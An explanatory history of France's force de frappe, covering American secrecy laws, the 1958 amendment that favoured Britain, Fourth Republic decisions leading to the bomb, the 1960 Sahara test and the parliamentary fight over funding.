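# France's Independent Nuclear Force and Its Exclusion from the Anglo-American Nuclear Partnership

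## What was the force de frappe, and what was France excluded from?

*Force de frappe*, or "strike force", is the usual name for France's independent nuclear force. France exploded its first atomic bomb in the Algerian Sahara in February 1960, becoming the fourth nuclear power after the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain. The force began with bombers in 1964, and France later added land-based missiles and missile-carrying submarines. France designed its weapons without the American help that Britain had from 1958.

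Accounts differ on why it did so. In one, France worked alone because the United States kept its nuclear knowledge to itself after 1945, then resumed sharing it with Britain in 1958 but not with France. The Nuclear Museum's *French Nuclear Program* (2017) leans towards this explanation, contrasting an independent French programme with strict American secrecy. Another account attributes the choice to Paris, and usually to Charles de Gaulle, who led the Free French during the war and returned to power in June 1958. In Diploweb's *Entretien. Quelle est l'histoire de la dissuasion nucléaire française ?* (2026), the historian Yannick Pincé objects to this emphasis on de Gaulle. He points out that French physicists patented the principle of the weapon before the war, and that the governments of the Fourth Republic, the regime de Gaulle replaced, carried the military programme forward from 1952.

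Pincé dates the start of the French programme to several years before the 1958 law that favoured Britain, so that law cannot have prompted it. American secrecy in general is a more likely cause, since it goes back to the war. The argument about exclusion therefore depends largely on what exactly the United States withheld, from whom, and when.

### Bombs, bombers and NATO

A country that wants a nuclear force needs fissile material (the material that explodes), a working warhead design, and a delivery system (the aircraft, missile or submarine that carries the warhead to its target). The fissile material is usually the hardest to get, and there are two ways to get it.

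Less than one per cent of natural uranium is the isotope uranium-235, and an enrichment plant raises that share to around 90 per cent for a bomb. In the 1950s, plants did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers, which used enormous amounts of electricity. Plutonium hardly exists in nature, so reactors make it from ordinary uranium, and chemists then dissolve the used fuel to extract it. France took the plutonium route first. By 1964 its three production reactors at Marcoule could make about 160 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, according to NonPro Archive's *French Nuclear Weapons Program* (1964).

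France was also a founding member of NATO, the Western alliance formed in 1949. Besides the promise of mutual defence, NATO has an integrated command, which places national forces under common commanders in peacetime. The top commander in Europe has always been an American. In December 1957 the NATO heads of government agreed to set up a stockpile of American nuclear warheads for the alliance. The allies would supply the aircraft, launchers and crews, while the United States kept custody of the warheads. An ally could thus train for nuclear war without owning a nuclear weapon, but could not fire one unless Washington agreed. Britain put its own nuclear force into the NATO structure as soon as it deployed it (Martins 2016, *Deterrence*), but France never did so with its force.

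### The French scientists in the wartime project

French physicists had been among the leaders in nuclear research, which makes France's later exclusion rather odd. In the spring of 1939, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris, which included Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski, showed that a uranium nucleus releases several neutrons when it splits. These neutrons can split other nuclei and keep a chain reaction going. When Germany invaded France, Halban and Kowarski sailed for Britain with nearly all of the world's stock of heavy water, which slows neutrons enough for natural uranium to sustain a reaction.

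They carried on in Cambridge. At the end of 1942 the British moved the work to a joint Anglo-Canadian laboratory in Montreal, with Halban as its first director. Kowarski came over in 1944 and led construction of a small heavy-water reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, the first reactor to run outside the United States. Three other Frenchmen joined the Montreal laboratory: Pierre Auger, who ran its physics division; Jules Guéron, a chemist who had joined the Free French in London; and Bertrand Goldschmidt, another chemist, who had spent several months of 1942 in Chicago with the Americans learning to separate plutonium.

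They understood heavy-water reactors, and few people outside the United States knew plutonium chemistry as well as Goldschmidt. But none of them had worked on the American enrichment plants or at Los Alamos, where the Americans designed the bomb. They could therefore take home most of what France needed to know to make plutonium, but not how to turn it into a weapon.

American officials tried to keep even that from reaching Paris. They relied on the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their work. Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation* records that the agreement also barred both countries from passing information about the project to third parties, which included France. The British, however, had earlier commitments to the French scientists and did not think they could hold them indefinitely. General Leslie Groves, the army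 officer in charge of the American project, wanted the scientists to stay in North America and keep quiet until the war was over.

When de Gaulle passed through Ottawa in July 1944, Guéron, with the agreement of Auger and Goldschmidt, spoke to him alone for a few minutes and told him that the Americans were building an atomic bomb. That November Halban visited Paris with British permission and saw Joliot-Curie, by then a Communist. Groves was furious, and for about a year Halban could neither work on the project nor leave North America. Groves could control documents and travel, but he could not stop Auger, Kowarski, Guéron and Goldschmidt from taking what they remembered back to France. All four went on to senior posts at the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the French atomic energy agency that de Gaulle founded in October 1945.

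### The McMahon Act

In August 1946 President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, also called the McMahon Act after Senator Brien McMahon, who introduced it. It was mainly a domestic law that moved American nuclear work from the army to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had to keep a new Joint Committee on Atomic Energy in Congress informed. McMahon's first version offered some hope of scientific exchange with other countries. Then, in February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy network in Canada, and the British physicist Alan Nunn May, who had worked in the Montreal laboratory, later went to prison. Brown illustrates the mood with the title of the bill's section 10, which changed from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

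The finished act created a category called "restricted data", which covered the manufacture and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissile material, and the use of that material to generate power. It therefore included civilian as well as military knowledge. Passing such data to a foreign country was a crime with a maximum penalty of death.

The ban applied to every country, not just France. Britain had the most to lose, because it had joined in the wartime project and expected the partnership to continue. In 1948 Britain gave up its rights under the Quebec Agreement and let the Americans have more of the available uranium in exchange for some technical information. France had no such arrangement. Britain's did not last long, because in February 1950 the Americans learned that Klaus Fuchs, head of theoretical physics in the British programme, had spied for the Soviet Union while at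 Los Alamos.

The United States distrusted its allies in general during these years. One policy paper in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs, Volume II* instructed officials to assume that atomic information given to allies would leak to the Soviet Union at a "very high" rate. Congress loosened the law slightly in 1954, which allowed a NATO-wide agreement that took effect in March 1956. The agreement gave alliance planners information about the effects and use of nuclear weapons but did not help anyone make them.

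Britain, meanwhile, had tested its own bomb in October 1952 and decided in 1954 to build a hydrogen bomb. By the summer of 1956 its bombers were coming into service with a few weapons, and the US Air Force decided to share some of its target plans with the British. The Suez crisis that autumn interrupted the talks. British hopes of full cooperation revived in October 1957, when the Soviet satellite Sputnik made American leaders feel suddenly vulnerable. Harold Macmillan, the British prime minister, wrote to Eisenhower suggesting that they pool their efforts, and soon went to Washington to meet him. After the meeting, Eisenhower was ready to ask Congress to change the law.

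### The 1958 amendment and "substantial progress"

Public Law 85-479, enacted on 2 July 1958, kept the general ban but made two sets of exceptions to it.

The more generous set was, on its face, open to any ally that made "substantial and material contributions" to the common defence. The United States could give such an ally the information it needed to draw up defence plans, train its forces in using nuclear weapons, assess what an enemy could do, and develop delivery systems that fitted American warheads. It could also supply military reactors, such as those that drive submarines, and their fuel. It could supply certain equipment for the delivery systems too, provided that the equipment did not "contribute significantly" to the ally's ability to design or make a weapon.

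A stricter rule covered the weapon itself. The United States could share design information, the non-nuclear parts of a bomb, and uranium or plutonium for bombs only with a country that "has made substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons". For information and nuclear material, the transfer also had to be necessary to improve the recipient's weapon-making. Together, the two rules barred help that would make a beginner significantly better at building bombs, but let the president authorise such help for an ally that had already made substantial progress.

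The president also had to find that each agreement would promote American security without unreasonable risk. The agreement then had to wait before Congress for sixty days, during which Congress could vote it down. For the rest of the Congress then sitting, the wait was only thirty days, so the US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement, which covers weapons information and materials, could be signed on 3 July and take effect on 4 August.

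The statute did not define "substantial progress", but the Joint Committee's report on the bill did. The ally had to be able to make a variety of weapons on its own, and to have the laboratories, factories, test site and trained staff that go with them. Neither theoretical knowledge nor a limited number of test explosions was enough.

In 1958 Britain was the only ally that fit this description. The Federation of American Scientists (1958) reported in its July newsletter that the Senate debate had made clear that only Britain was meant to qualify at present. The federation had worried that the original bill would spread nuclear weapons to more and more countries, though it was willing to treat Britain as a special case. Senator Clinton Anderson shared this worry, and his amendments extended the "substantial progress" condition to the non-nuclear parts of weapons. He feared that an ally might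 otherwise assemble what he called a "do-it-yourself" bomb kit.

The standard looks as if it was written for Britain, the one country sure to meet it, though it was formally neutral. The law named no country, and France could have qualified one day with enough bombs and factories. But the administration had proposed the change after a meeting with the British prime minister, the Senate passed it on the understanding that only Britain would benefit, and the two governments signed their agreement the day after it became law.

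In July 1959 Paul-Henri Spaak, NATO's secretary general, wrote that he understood the United States was ready to offer France the same treatment as Britain. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in France* (1959) called this "entirely incorrect" and expressed concern that it would give de Gaulle "dangerously inaccurate ideas". The Joint Committee had just reaffirmed its strict definition and its concern about the spread of nuclear weapons.

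France's first test, on 13 February 1960, did not change American policy. Within days the White House stated, in press answers headed *Atomic Energy Act*, that it had no proposal to amend the law before Congress or in preparation. France tested again on 1 April. Ten days later John McCone, the chairman of the AEC, met the heads of the CEA in Paris, and Pierre Couture, its administrator, asked how the two tests affected France's eligibility. According to the State Department's *Despatch From the Embassy in France to the Department of State* (1960), McCone answered that the statute and the committee's report ruled out a finding that France had made enough progress. Couture offered to receive an American mission to judge French progress, but McCone saw no advantage in it for the time being. He also refused help with underground testing, which would have undercut the American position in the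 disarmament talks at Geneva.

Goldschmidt attended the meeting, sixteen years after Ottawa, and asked whether France might at least get enriched uranium for weapons, since its diffusion plant was going to be so expensive. McCone conceded that uranium could be considered separately from design information and that the political climate might change the following year, but he promised nothing.

Concerns about proliferation and French security lay behind the legal reason for excluding France. The Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describes how American officials had for some years regarded France as the likely "fourth country". Many of them did not want a fifth and a sixth to follow. They also doubted that France could keep secrets. As late as September 1961, a member of the Joint Committee asked in open session whether French security had improved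 enough to be acceptable. The doubt may have been sincere, but it does not explain very well why Britain was admitted and France was not, since the spies Fuchs, Nunn May and Donald Maclean, the diplomat who had handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington, were all British subjects.

### What each ally could receive in 1959

The resulting ranking is easy to reconstruct from the agreements in force by the end of 1959, though the law never set it out explicitly.

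| Country | Weapon designs, weapon parts and bomb material | Information for training and war planning | Submarine reactors |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Its own, plus British design information in exchange | Its own | Its own |
| Britain | Yes | Yes | Reactor, fuel and design information |
| France | No | Only what NATO's planners received | Fuel for a prototype on land |
| West Germany | No | Yes, under its own agreement of 1959 | No agreement |

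West Germany had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954, yet by 1959 it could receive training information that France could not. The Netherlands, Greece and Turkey had signed similar agreements that year. An official American history, *Mutual Defense and NATO*, lists France alongside them as having a "more restricted" agreement than Britain's. That is accurate but easy to misread, because the French agreement of 7 May 1959 provided for [the sale of enriched uranium for a land-based prototype of a submarine engine], as the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it explains, and not for sharing training information.

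France did not sign a training agreement like Germany's until July 1961. At the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's hearing that September, *Agreement for Cooperation for Mutual Defense Purposes with the Republic of France* (1961), Senator John Pastore asked why it had taken so long. U. Alexis Johnson of the State Department blamed ordinary delays, "both French and our own". But the two countries had also disagreed over who would control the weapons. On 5 July 1958, two days after the British agreement, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told de Gaulle that the United States was prepared to see French forces fully trained in nuclear weapons and would also help with submarine propulsion. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1958), de Gaulle replied that weapons France could use only on an American order had "little interest" for him. France then refused to have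 American warheads on its soil unless it had primary control of them.

So France is partly responsible for the gap in the training column, but not for the gap in the weapons column. The 1961 agreement did nothing to close the weapons gap. Pastore asked Johnson whether it changed the American policy of not helping France develop and test nuclear weapons, and Johnson said that it did not "in any way". The agreement let French crews learn how to load an American bomb, check it and monitor it in flight, but not how to build one.

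The Americans were much more relaxed about matters other than weapons. At the Paris meeting of April 1960, McCone foresaw no great difficulty in selling France highly enriched uranium for an experimental civilian reactor. The AEC had even told the CEA that it would not object if the French ordered unclassified American parts for their diffusion plant. The American restrictions were therefore fairly specific: they denied France weapon designs, weapon parts and material for weapons, along with the standing of a country allowed to have them.

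### Chronology, 1939–1974

- **Spring 1939:** Joliot-Curie's team shows that fission releases extra neutrons, and files patents.
- **June 1940:** Halban and Kowarski take France's heavy water to Britain.
- **August 1943:** Britain and the United States sign the Quebec Agreement.
- **July 1944:** French scientists tell de Gaulle about the bomb in Ottawa.
- **October 1945:** De Gaulle founds the CEA.
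- **August 1946:** Truman signs the McMahon Act.
- **1952:** France adopts its first five-year atomic plan.
- **3 October 1952:** Britain tests its first atomic bomb.
- **1954:** Pierre Mendès France's government moves towards a French bomb.
- **1956:** After Suez, Guy Mollet's government asks for a test site and orders a prototype nuclear bomber.
- **October 1957:** The Soviet Union launches Sputnik.
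- **June 1958:** De Gaulle returns to power.
- **2 July 1958:** The amendment to the US Atomic Energy Act becomes law.
- **3 July 1958:** The United States and Britain sign the Mutual Defence Agreement.
- **17 September 1958:** De Gaulle proposes a three-power directorate to Eisenhower and Macmillan.
- **7 May 1959:** The United States agrees to sell France fuel for a submarine reactor prototype.
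- **13 February 1960:** France tests its first atomic bomb.
- **27 July 1961:** France and the United States sign a nuclear training agreement.
- **21 December 1962:** Britain accepts American Polaris missiles at Nassau.
- **14 January 1963:** De Gaulle publicly refuses Polaris.
- **October 1964:** The first French nuclear bombers go on alert.
- **March 1966:** De Gaulle announces that France will leave NATO's integrated command.
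- **22 August 1967:** French and NATO commanders agree on nuclear support for French forces in Germany.
- **August 1968:** France tests its first hydrogen bomb.
- **January 1972:** The first French missile submarine goes on patrol.
- **1973:** President Nixon proposes nuclear exchanges with France.
- **19 June 1974:** NATO's Ottawa Declaration recognises that the British and French forces add to the alliance's deterrent.

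## Why did France start a weapons programme before de Gaulle returned to power?

France had set a date for its first nuclear test before de Gaulle took office in June 1958. On 11 April 1958 Félix Gaillard, one of the last prime ministers of the Fourth Republic, ordered preparations for a series of explosions starting in the first quarter of 1960, and France tested its first bomb that February. His order followed years of smaller steps, most of which ministers could describe as something other than building a bomb. In the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle's *La dissuasion nucléaire française depuis De Gaulle* (2025), the historian Frédéric Fogacci calls this policy a kind of "non-choice". Governments wanted an independent deterrent, European unity, reconciliation with Germany, the Atlantic alliance and a French Algeria, and they never decided which mattered most.

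### From the CEA to the plan of 1952

De Gaulle had a part in founding the CEA as head of the provisional government. He received the founding ordinance on 14 October 1945, and his ministers approved it four days later, according to the CEA's *Pioniere von gestern Wegbereiter von morgen*. *L'atome, de la recherche à l'industrie* (Lovérini, 1996) describes the CEA's mission as covering science, industry and national defence.

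But de Gaulle resigned in January 1946, and the CEA did little about defence for the next few years. According to Patterson's *The Force de Frappe* (1966), a paper for the US Army War College, the CEA spent its first five years obtaining and refining nuclear materials, building research reactors and training staff. Some French writers blamed the lack of defence work on Joliot-Curie, its first high commissioner and a Communist. The CEA also had very little to build a bomb with, since its first reactor, Zoé, did not start until December 1948.

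By 1951 the physicist Francis Perrin had replaced Joliot-Curie, and Pierre Guillaumat, who was close to de Gaulle, had become the CEA's administrator general. The following year Gaillard, then a junior minister, presented the first five-year plan for atomic energy. Officially, the reactors planned for Marcoule were for experiments in generating electricity. But Soutou (2011), in *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire*, sees obvious ulterior military motives in the design. Operators could remove fuel after a short time without shutting the reactor down, which yields plutonium suited to weapons. The target was more than 50 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for at least five bombs at Soutou's figure of five to ten kilograms each, though the plan did not order any bombs.

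The French parliament adopted this plan in July 1952 and Britain did not test its first bomb until October, so the British bomb cannot have prompted it. The bomb mattered more later, when French officials could point out that a European neighbour of similar size had one.

### Mendès France's meeting, December 1954

Gaillard's plan soon conflicted with the European Defence Community (EDC) treaty, which France, West Germany and four other countries had signed in May 1952. The treaty would create a joint army, letting West Germany rearm without a national army. To keep nuclear weapons out of German hands, it limited each member to 500 grams of plutonium a year. All members had equal rights, so the limit also applied to France, and it was about a hundredth of the output Gaillard planned.

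Theatrum Belli's *5 février 1956 : la France posait les fondements de sa souveraineté nucléaire* recounts that Guillaumat fought the European Defence Community treaty's plutonium limit from inside the CEA. De Gaulle opposed the treaty from outside the government. The National Assembly rejected it on 30 August 1954, and Soutou considers the plutonium limit one of the main reasons for the rejection, and the least known.

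The allies then found another way to rearm West Germany. Under the Paris Agreements of October 1954, West Germany would join NATO with its own army but promise not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, a promise France did not have to make. The end of the European Defence Community (EDC) thus left France, but not West Germany, free to build a bomb, which suited the French atomic energy commission (CEA) very well.

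Pierre Mendès France, prime minister throughout this period, had come to power in June 1954 to end the war in Indochina, a month after the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu. That defeat is hard to connect directly with the bomb. Billaud and Journé (2008), in a history of the French hydrogen bomb, write that many decision makers were reluctant to start a long and expensive programme while France had colonial wars to fight in Indochina and then Algeria. If anything, the fighting in Indochina had delayed the bomb, and the revolt in Algeria began only a few months after that war ended.

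The evidence for NATO's influence is better. In 1954 the alliance was adopting the American "New Look" strategy, which relied on nuclear weapons to deter or defeat a Soviet attack. According to Soutou's account in the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle volume, France's Defence Committee discussed the change on 10 September and concluded that France would be "totally marginalised" without nuclear weapons of its own. An ally without them would presumably supply troops for a war that others planned and could start.

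The French had good reason to worry about this. A White House memorandum of 8 December 1954 recorded Eisenhower's view that, if American forces stayed in Europe, the United States had to remain free to decide alone to use atomic weapons when those forces were threatened.

On 26 December Mendès France called together ministers, officers and scientists, who agreed to begin a technical process "that could lead to the atomic bomb". This wording allowed them to stop short of a bomb, because the early stages of civilian and military work were much the same. People who were at the meeting told Soutou that everyone there knew they were choosing the weapon. Historians have had to rely partly on such memories, including General Jean Crépin's later revelations, which *L'historiographie française relative au nucléaire* (2011) mentions. In its timeline, the CEA (2025) says only that Mendès France launched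 the "decision-making process" in favour of nuclear weapons.

Four days after the meeting, as the State Department noted, the Assembly ratified the Paris Agreements, which opened NATO to West Germany. Mendès France lost office in February 1955. Because he had not announced the weapons work when he started it, his successors could continue it without having to defend it.

### How officials kept the work going

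In October 1954 the armed forces formed a committee on nuclear explosives and attached its members to the CEA. The Indian Defence Review dates the next step to 28 December 1954, when the CEA acquired a Bureau d'études générales (Bureau of General Studies), a name that disguised its purpose. Colonel Albert Buchalet took charge of the bureau in 1955, and its staff recruited specialists, bought land, built laboratories and did the research needed for a weapon.

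In May 1955, under the next prime minister, Edgar Faure, the ministers for the armed forces, finance and atomic energy discreetly agreed that the armed forces would pay the CEA to enlarge Marcoule. They added a third reactor and a plutonium extraction plant, and made plutonium the site's main purpose. The agreement did not mention a bomb, but Patterson argues that plutonium on this scale had no other possible use at the time. He adds that the ministers had also tacitly agreed that the CEA, not the military, would run any weapons programme.

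Officials could do all this because a bomb and a civilian programme at first need many of the same things: uranium, reactors, chemists and a way to extract plutonium. Guillaumat could therefore ask a cautious minister to approve each of these in turn without making him choose between a bomb and a civilian programme. Guillaumat and Perrin also kept their posts from December 1954 to May 1958, while France had six prime ministers. Fogacci concludes that the continuity was more administrative and military than political.

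The officials did not necessarily deceive their ministers. Three ministers signed the 1955 agreement, and Mendès France had chaired the meeting that began the work. Secrecy suited both sides because the CEA got its plutonium and the politicians avoided a vote that might have split their coalitions.

A plan for a European atomic energy community, Euratom, nearly upset the arrangement. The six countries that had signed the EDC treaty began discussing it in 1955. Under one early version, members would have given up atomic weapons and placed all their atomic energy production under a supranational authority. CVCE (1997), an archive on European integration, reproduces a French note objecting that France would have "her hands tied" while the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union went on making atomic weapons.

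The final treaty exempted military material from Euratom's controls. During the negotiations, Guy Mollet, the Socialist who became prime minister early in 1956, kept France's right to make a bomb. But he told the Assembly that he and his party would make every effort to stop France from using that right.

### Suez and Mollet's change of course

In July 1956 President Nasser of Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal. France and Britain secretly agreed with Israel that Israeli troops would invade Sinai and that French and British troops would then intervene, officially to protect the canal but in fact to overthrow Nasser. David Ben-Gurion, the Israeli prime minister, needed persuading. On 25 October Mollet's government decided to help Israel build a reactor and a plutonium extraction plant, which Soutou believes was in return for Ben-Gurion's agreement. France was therefore willing to give Israel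 the means of making a bomb before the Suez operation ran into trouble.

The operation collapsed soon after the landings. The Soviet Union hinted at rocket attacks on London and Paris, and the United States refused to support the falling pound. On 6 November Britain accepted a ceasefire, and France had little choice but to follow. Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, was in Paris that day on a previously planned visit. *The Relance Européenne and the Nuclear Dimension of Franco-German Rapprochement* describes how he and Mollet used the visit to agree the outlines of a compromise on Euratom and the common market.

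Jean Soissons, in a history from the Académie de l'air et de l'espace (2020), names Suez and the signing of the NATO treaty as the two events of great importance for French military policy before 1958. Vaïsse (2009) places Suez in a longer series of quarrels. French governments had repeatedly asked their allies for support outside the Atlantic area, especially in the Mediterranean and the Middle East, and for a share in directing the alliance's strategy. He writes that by 1958 Suez, American pressure over the EDC and American support for decolonisation had produced a crisis of confidence in the alliance.

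The effect on the bomb programme was quick. On 30 November the defence minister and the secretary of state for atomic energy signed a new agreement covering 1957 to 1961, which, unlike the earlier one, mentioned explosions. The CEA was to supply the plutonium, make prototypes and carry out experimental atomic explosions, while the armed forces prepared and ran the test site. The CEA would also study how to build a uranium enrichment plant. In December the government launched the programme for a supersonic bomber to carry the weapon.

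On 19 December the American ambassador in Paris reported a conversation with Maurice Bourgès-Maunoury, the defence minister. The next day Isenbergh (1956), an embassy official, added that Bourgès-Maunoury had said nearly all the important political groups now agreed on producing nuclear weapons. The ambassador took the remark, though casual, as deliberate notice of a firm position, and understood it to mean that Mollet had dropped his promise to the Assembly. He now saw much less chance of dissuading France from building a bomb by training its forces or giving them custody of American weapons, but he did not rule out that another government might change course.

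Fogacci calls Suez an "accelerator" of the French weapons programme, which fits the dates. The Bureau of General Studies was nearly two years old by the time of the crisis, and the armed forces had been paying for Marcoule since 1955. Officers and engineers already wanted a bomb, and Suez persuaded politicians such as Mollet who had resisted it. Patterson hardly mentions the crisis and credits military men, above all General Pierre Gallois of the air force, who had argued since 1954 that the ability to destroy as few as twenty Soviet cities would deter an attack on France.

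### Gaillard's order, April 1958

Even after 1956, ministers had not set a date for a test. In the CEA and Fondation Charles de Gaulle volume, Fogacci retells a story about Perrin visiting Gaillard, who had become prime minister in November 1957. Perrin warned him that in a few months the CEA would be bringing the bomb to his courtyard in a wheelbarrow, and that the government would have to say what it wanted done with it. The CEA's job, he said, was to build the bomb, not to work out how to use it. Perrin was exaggerating, since the test was still two years away, but his picture of an undecided government was fairly accurate.

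Early in 1958 Gaillard decided in principle to build a plutonium bomb and test it in 1960, according to ICAAD's *The Major Decisions That Led to the French Nuclear Tests*. The order of 11 April instructed the CEA and the armed forces to act on this decision, but they were to carry out the explosions only when the government told them to, so the final decision was still to come. The order also did not specify how many bombs France would build or what they were for. Four days later the Assembly brought down Gaillard's government in a dispute over North Africa, in which many deputies resented American mediation.

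### The agreements with West Germany and Italy

Gaillard's government looked for European partners. In mid-November 1957, a few weeks after Sputnik and the Eisenhower–Macmillan meeting in Washington, ministers discussed making nuclear weapons with West German and Italian money and scientists if the Americans and British went on discriminating against their other allies. On 28 November the French, West German and Italian defence ministers, Jacques Chaban-Delmas, Franz Josef Strauss and Paolo Emilio Taviani, signed a secret protocol in Rome on joint work on modern arms, including nuclear research.

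France had already sought partners in 1955, when it pressed for a joint European enrichment plant, with construction to start by early 1957, according to CVCE's *Plans for a European isotope separation plant*. The Americans and British had also anticipated an agreement like the Rome protocol. The US State Department's *Paper Agreed Upon at the Conference at Bermuda*, from March 1957, refers to France's "evident intentions" to make nuclear weapons and to cooperate with West Germany to an unknown extent. It lists three possible responses: opposing any such programme, joining it to influence it, or staying neutral.

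Each of the three countries had something to gain. West Germany could not make nuclear weapons at home, but it could help pay for French ones. France wanted German skill in chemistry and precision machine tools, and wanted both partners to share the cost. Soutou says nobody knows exactly how far the cooperation would have gone beyond an enrichment plant, but he is sure the partners would have had some access to the weapons. Either two governments would have had to agree before one was fired, or France would have stored the bombs and handed them over in a crisis. The more cautious participants hoped at least to persuade the United States to supply nuclear weapons to the Europeans, now that Soviet missiles threatened American cities and made the American guarantee look less certain.

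The agreement did not stay secret for long. On 14 January 1958, Taviani told American diplomats in Rome that each of the three countries meant to have a small stockpile of warheads by 1963. The State Department decided not to protest, in case a protest pushed them further along. A week later, the three ministers met in Bonn and put the nuclear work on hold. They did announce some of their other plans, which the N.Z. Press Association's *France, Germany, Italy End Defence Talks* reported could have a "far-reaching effect" on European defence. In February, Chauvel (1958) informed Paris in *Telegram from Jean Chauvel to Christian Pineau* that the British representative had asked which arms the agreement covered and whether there were other agreements like it.

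On 8 April, three days before Gaillard's order, the ministers resumed the nuclear work and agreed to share the cost of an enrichment plant in France. By June, Italian negotiators were ready to pay about 10 billion lire a year for 60 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

On 17 June 1958, little more than two weeks after taking office, de Gaulle told a small council of ministers and advisers to suspend nuclear cooperation with West Germany and Italy, on the ground that a country does not share atomic weapons. But the project may have been too weak to survive anyway. The CEA was still inviting West German officials to discuss the enrichment plant at the end of July, but Italy then withdrew, perhaps for lack of money. West Germany was also turning to American aircraft, which could hardly have carried a French bomb. The three countries continued their other military work together, and the Wilson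 Center's *Ministry of Defense Memorandum to the Minister of Defense Andreotti* (1960) contains progress reports from their joint committees.

Soutou argues that the agreements show the Fourth Republic had not yet made the bomb a matter of national independence. In 1957 it had also agreed to take short-range American nuclear missiles under NATO arrangements. Politique internationale's *Le parachute de secours* similarly describes the programme of 1952–54 as an attempt to raise France's standing within NATO. De Gaulle rejected sharing but kept nearly everything else. On 22 July he confirmed Gaillard's date for the test. Guillaumat became his minister for the armed forces, and in September the Bureau of General Studies openly became the CEA's weapons division.

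De Gaulle had less success in ending the help to Israel. He ordered a halt once he realised how large the project was, and France suspended its part in the plutonium plant. But Soutou finds that French officials, scientists and companies delayed carrying out the order for years, and probably did not tell de Gaulle everything they were still doing.

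## How did France build and test a bomb, and what did it cost?

When de Gaulle confirmed in July 1958 that France would test a bomb in early 1960, the date depended largely on how fast the CEA could make plutonium. The uranium came from France, where CEA prospectors had found a rich deposit at La Crouzille, near Limoges, in 1948, so no foreign government could attach conditions to it. At the end of 1949 Bertrand Goldschmidt's chemists extracted plutonium from the used fuel of Zoé, the first French reactor, but only a few milligrams, about a millionth of what a bomb needs.

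Marcoule, on the Rhône near Avignon, supplied the plutonium. Its first reactor started in January 1956, and two larger ones followed in 1958 and 1959. All three ran on natural uranium, with graphite to slow the neutrons, so France did not need an enrichment plant to fuel them. Patterson notes that Marcoule was the only possible source of material for the first test, since work on the enrichment plant at Pierrelatte had just begun.

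In December 1959 de Gaulle saw a prototype of the bomb. Patterson quotes him as saying that the important thing was to have done it "all by ourselves". This was nearly true, but France had drawn on what Goldschmidt learned in Chicago.

### The test of 13 February 1960

The armed forces had built their test base at Reggane, an oasis in the Algerian Sahara. Early on 13 February 1960 they exploded the bomb on top of a steel tower about 100 metres high. Its code name was Gerboise Bleue, after the jerboa, a small desert rodent. American estimates put the yield at 60 to 70 kilotons, equivalent to 60,000 to 70,000 tons of TNT. That was at least four times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, and about as much as the first American, Soviet and British tests combined. De Gaulle sent a telegram that began "Hurrah for France!" and declared the country stronger and prouder since that morning.

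Three smaller explosions followed at Reggane, the last on 25 April 1961, while rebel French generals held Algiers. France then moved its tests underground, into the granite of the Hoggar mountains further south. On 1 May 1962 it tested a prototype of the bomb its aircraft were to carry, and announced a yield of 50 kilotons. The tunnel failed to contain the explosion, and a radioactive cloud escaped over the soldiers and officials who had come to watch, including two government ministers.

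Protests began before the first test. In November 1959 the United Nations General Assembly asked France not to go ahead, and a group of African, British and American pacifists set out from Ghana by road for Reggane, but the French colonial authorities turned them back. After the first test, Ghana froze French assets and Morocco recalled its ambassador from Paris. Nigeria, which became independent in October 1960, expelled the French ambassador after the third test. The protests did not stop the programme, though they probably made underground testing more attractive.

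People lived in the oases around Reggane, nomads crossed the region, and Algerian labourers worked at the base alongside French soldiers, although French officials had described the test area as empty desert. A military map that France declassified in 2013 shows fallout from Gerboise Bleue drifting over much of West and Central Africa within days and reaching southern Europe about two weeks later. The doses at such distances were probably very small. Doses closer to the explosions are much less certain, and no reliable count exists of the people the tests made ill.

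France did not pass a general compensation law until January 2010. It covers people who were in the affected parts of the Sahara or French Polynesia during the tests and later developed one of the listed illnesses, most of which are cancers. Very few Algerians have received anything. Claimants have to document where they were in the 1960s. Former soldiers can usually do this from their service records, but nomads and day labourers usually cannot.

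### The programme law of 1960

In November 1959 de Gaulle told an audience of officers that France needed a "striking force" that could act at any moment and hit any point on earth. France might make the nuclear weapons or buy them, he said, but they had to belong to France. The tests at Reggane made it possible to manufacture bombs in series, and in 1960 his prime minister, Michel Debré, put a bill before parliament to pay for them. The bill authorised 11.8 billion new francs of military equipment for 1960 to 1964, with the nuclear force as its centrepiece.

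Debré did not have a majority for the bill, so he used Article 49 of the 1958 constitution, which lets a government stake its survival on a bill. The bill then passes without a vote unless an absolute majority of deputies supports a motion of censure. Deputies who opposed the bomb could therefore block the bill only by bringing down the government in the middle of the Algerian war.

Guy Mollet signed the first motion and opened the debate on it on 24 October 1960. More surprisingly, Félix Gaillard, who had ordered the preparations for the test, also signed it. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu intégral des séances* (1960), Mollet objected to Debré's claim to be only continuing the work of earlier governments. Mollet said that his own government had kept up atomic research to leave its successors a choice, and that the Socialists had not wanted it for military purposes,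 least of all for a purely national force. This is hard to reconcile with the agreement on atomic explosions that his ministers signed after Suez.

Mollet's argument about West Germany was stronger. If France rejected integrated defence and insisted on its own bomb, he asked, on what principle could it later refuse the Germans the same thing? He thought only a common Western defence could protect France, and that a national force would weaken it. The motion failed to get the 277 votes it needed.

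On 9 November the Senate rejected the bill by 186 votes to 83. Its resolution described a national strike force as "above all" a political act with deep international repercussions (Sénat, *Projet de loi de programme relative à certains équipements militaires*, 1960). The bill returned to the Assembly, where Debré again made it a question of confidence in the government and the opposition again tabled a censure motion.

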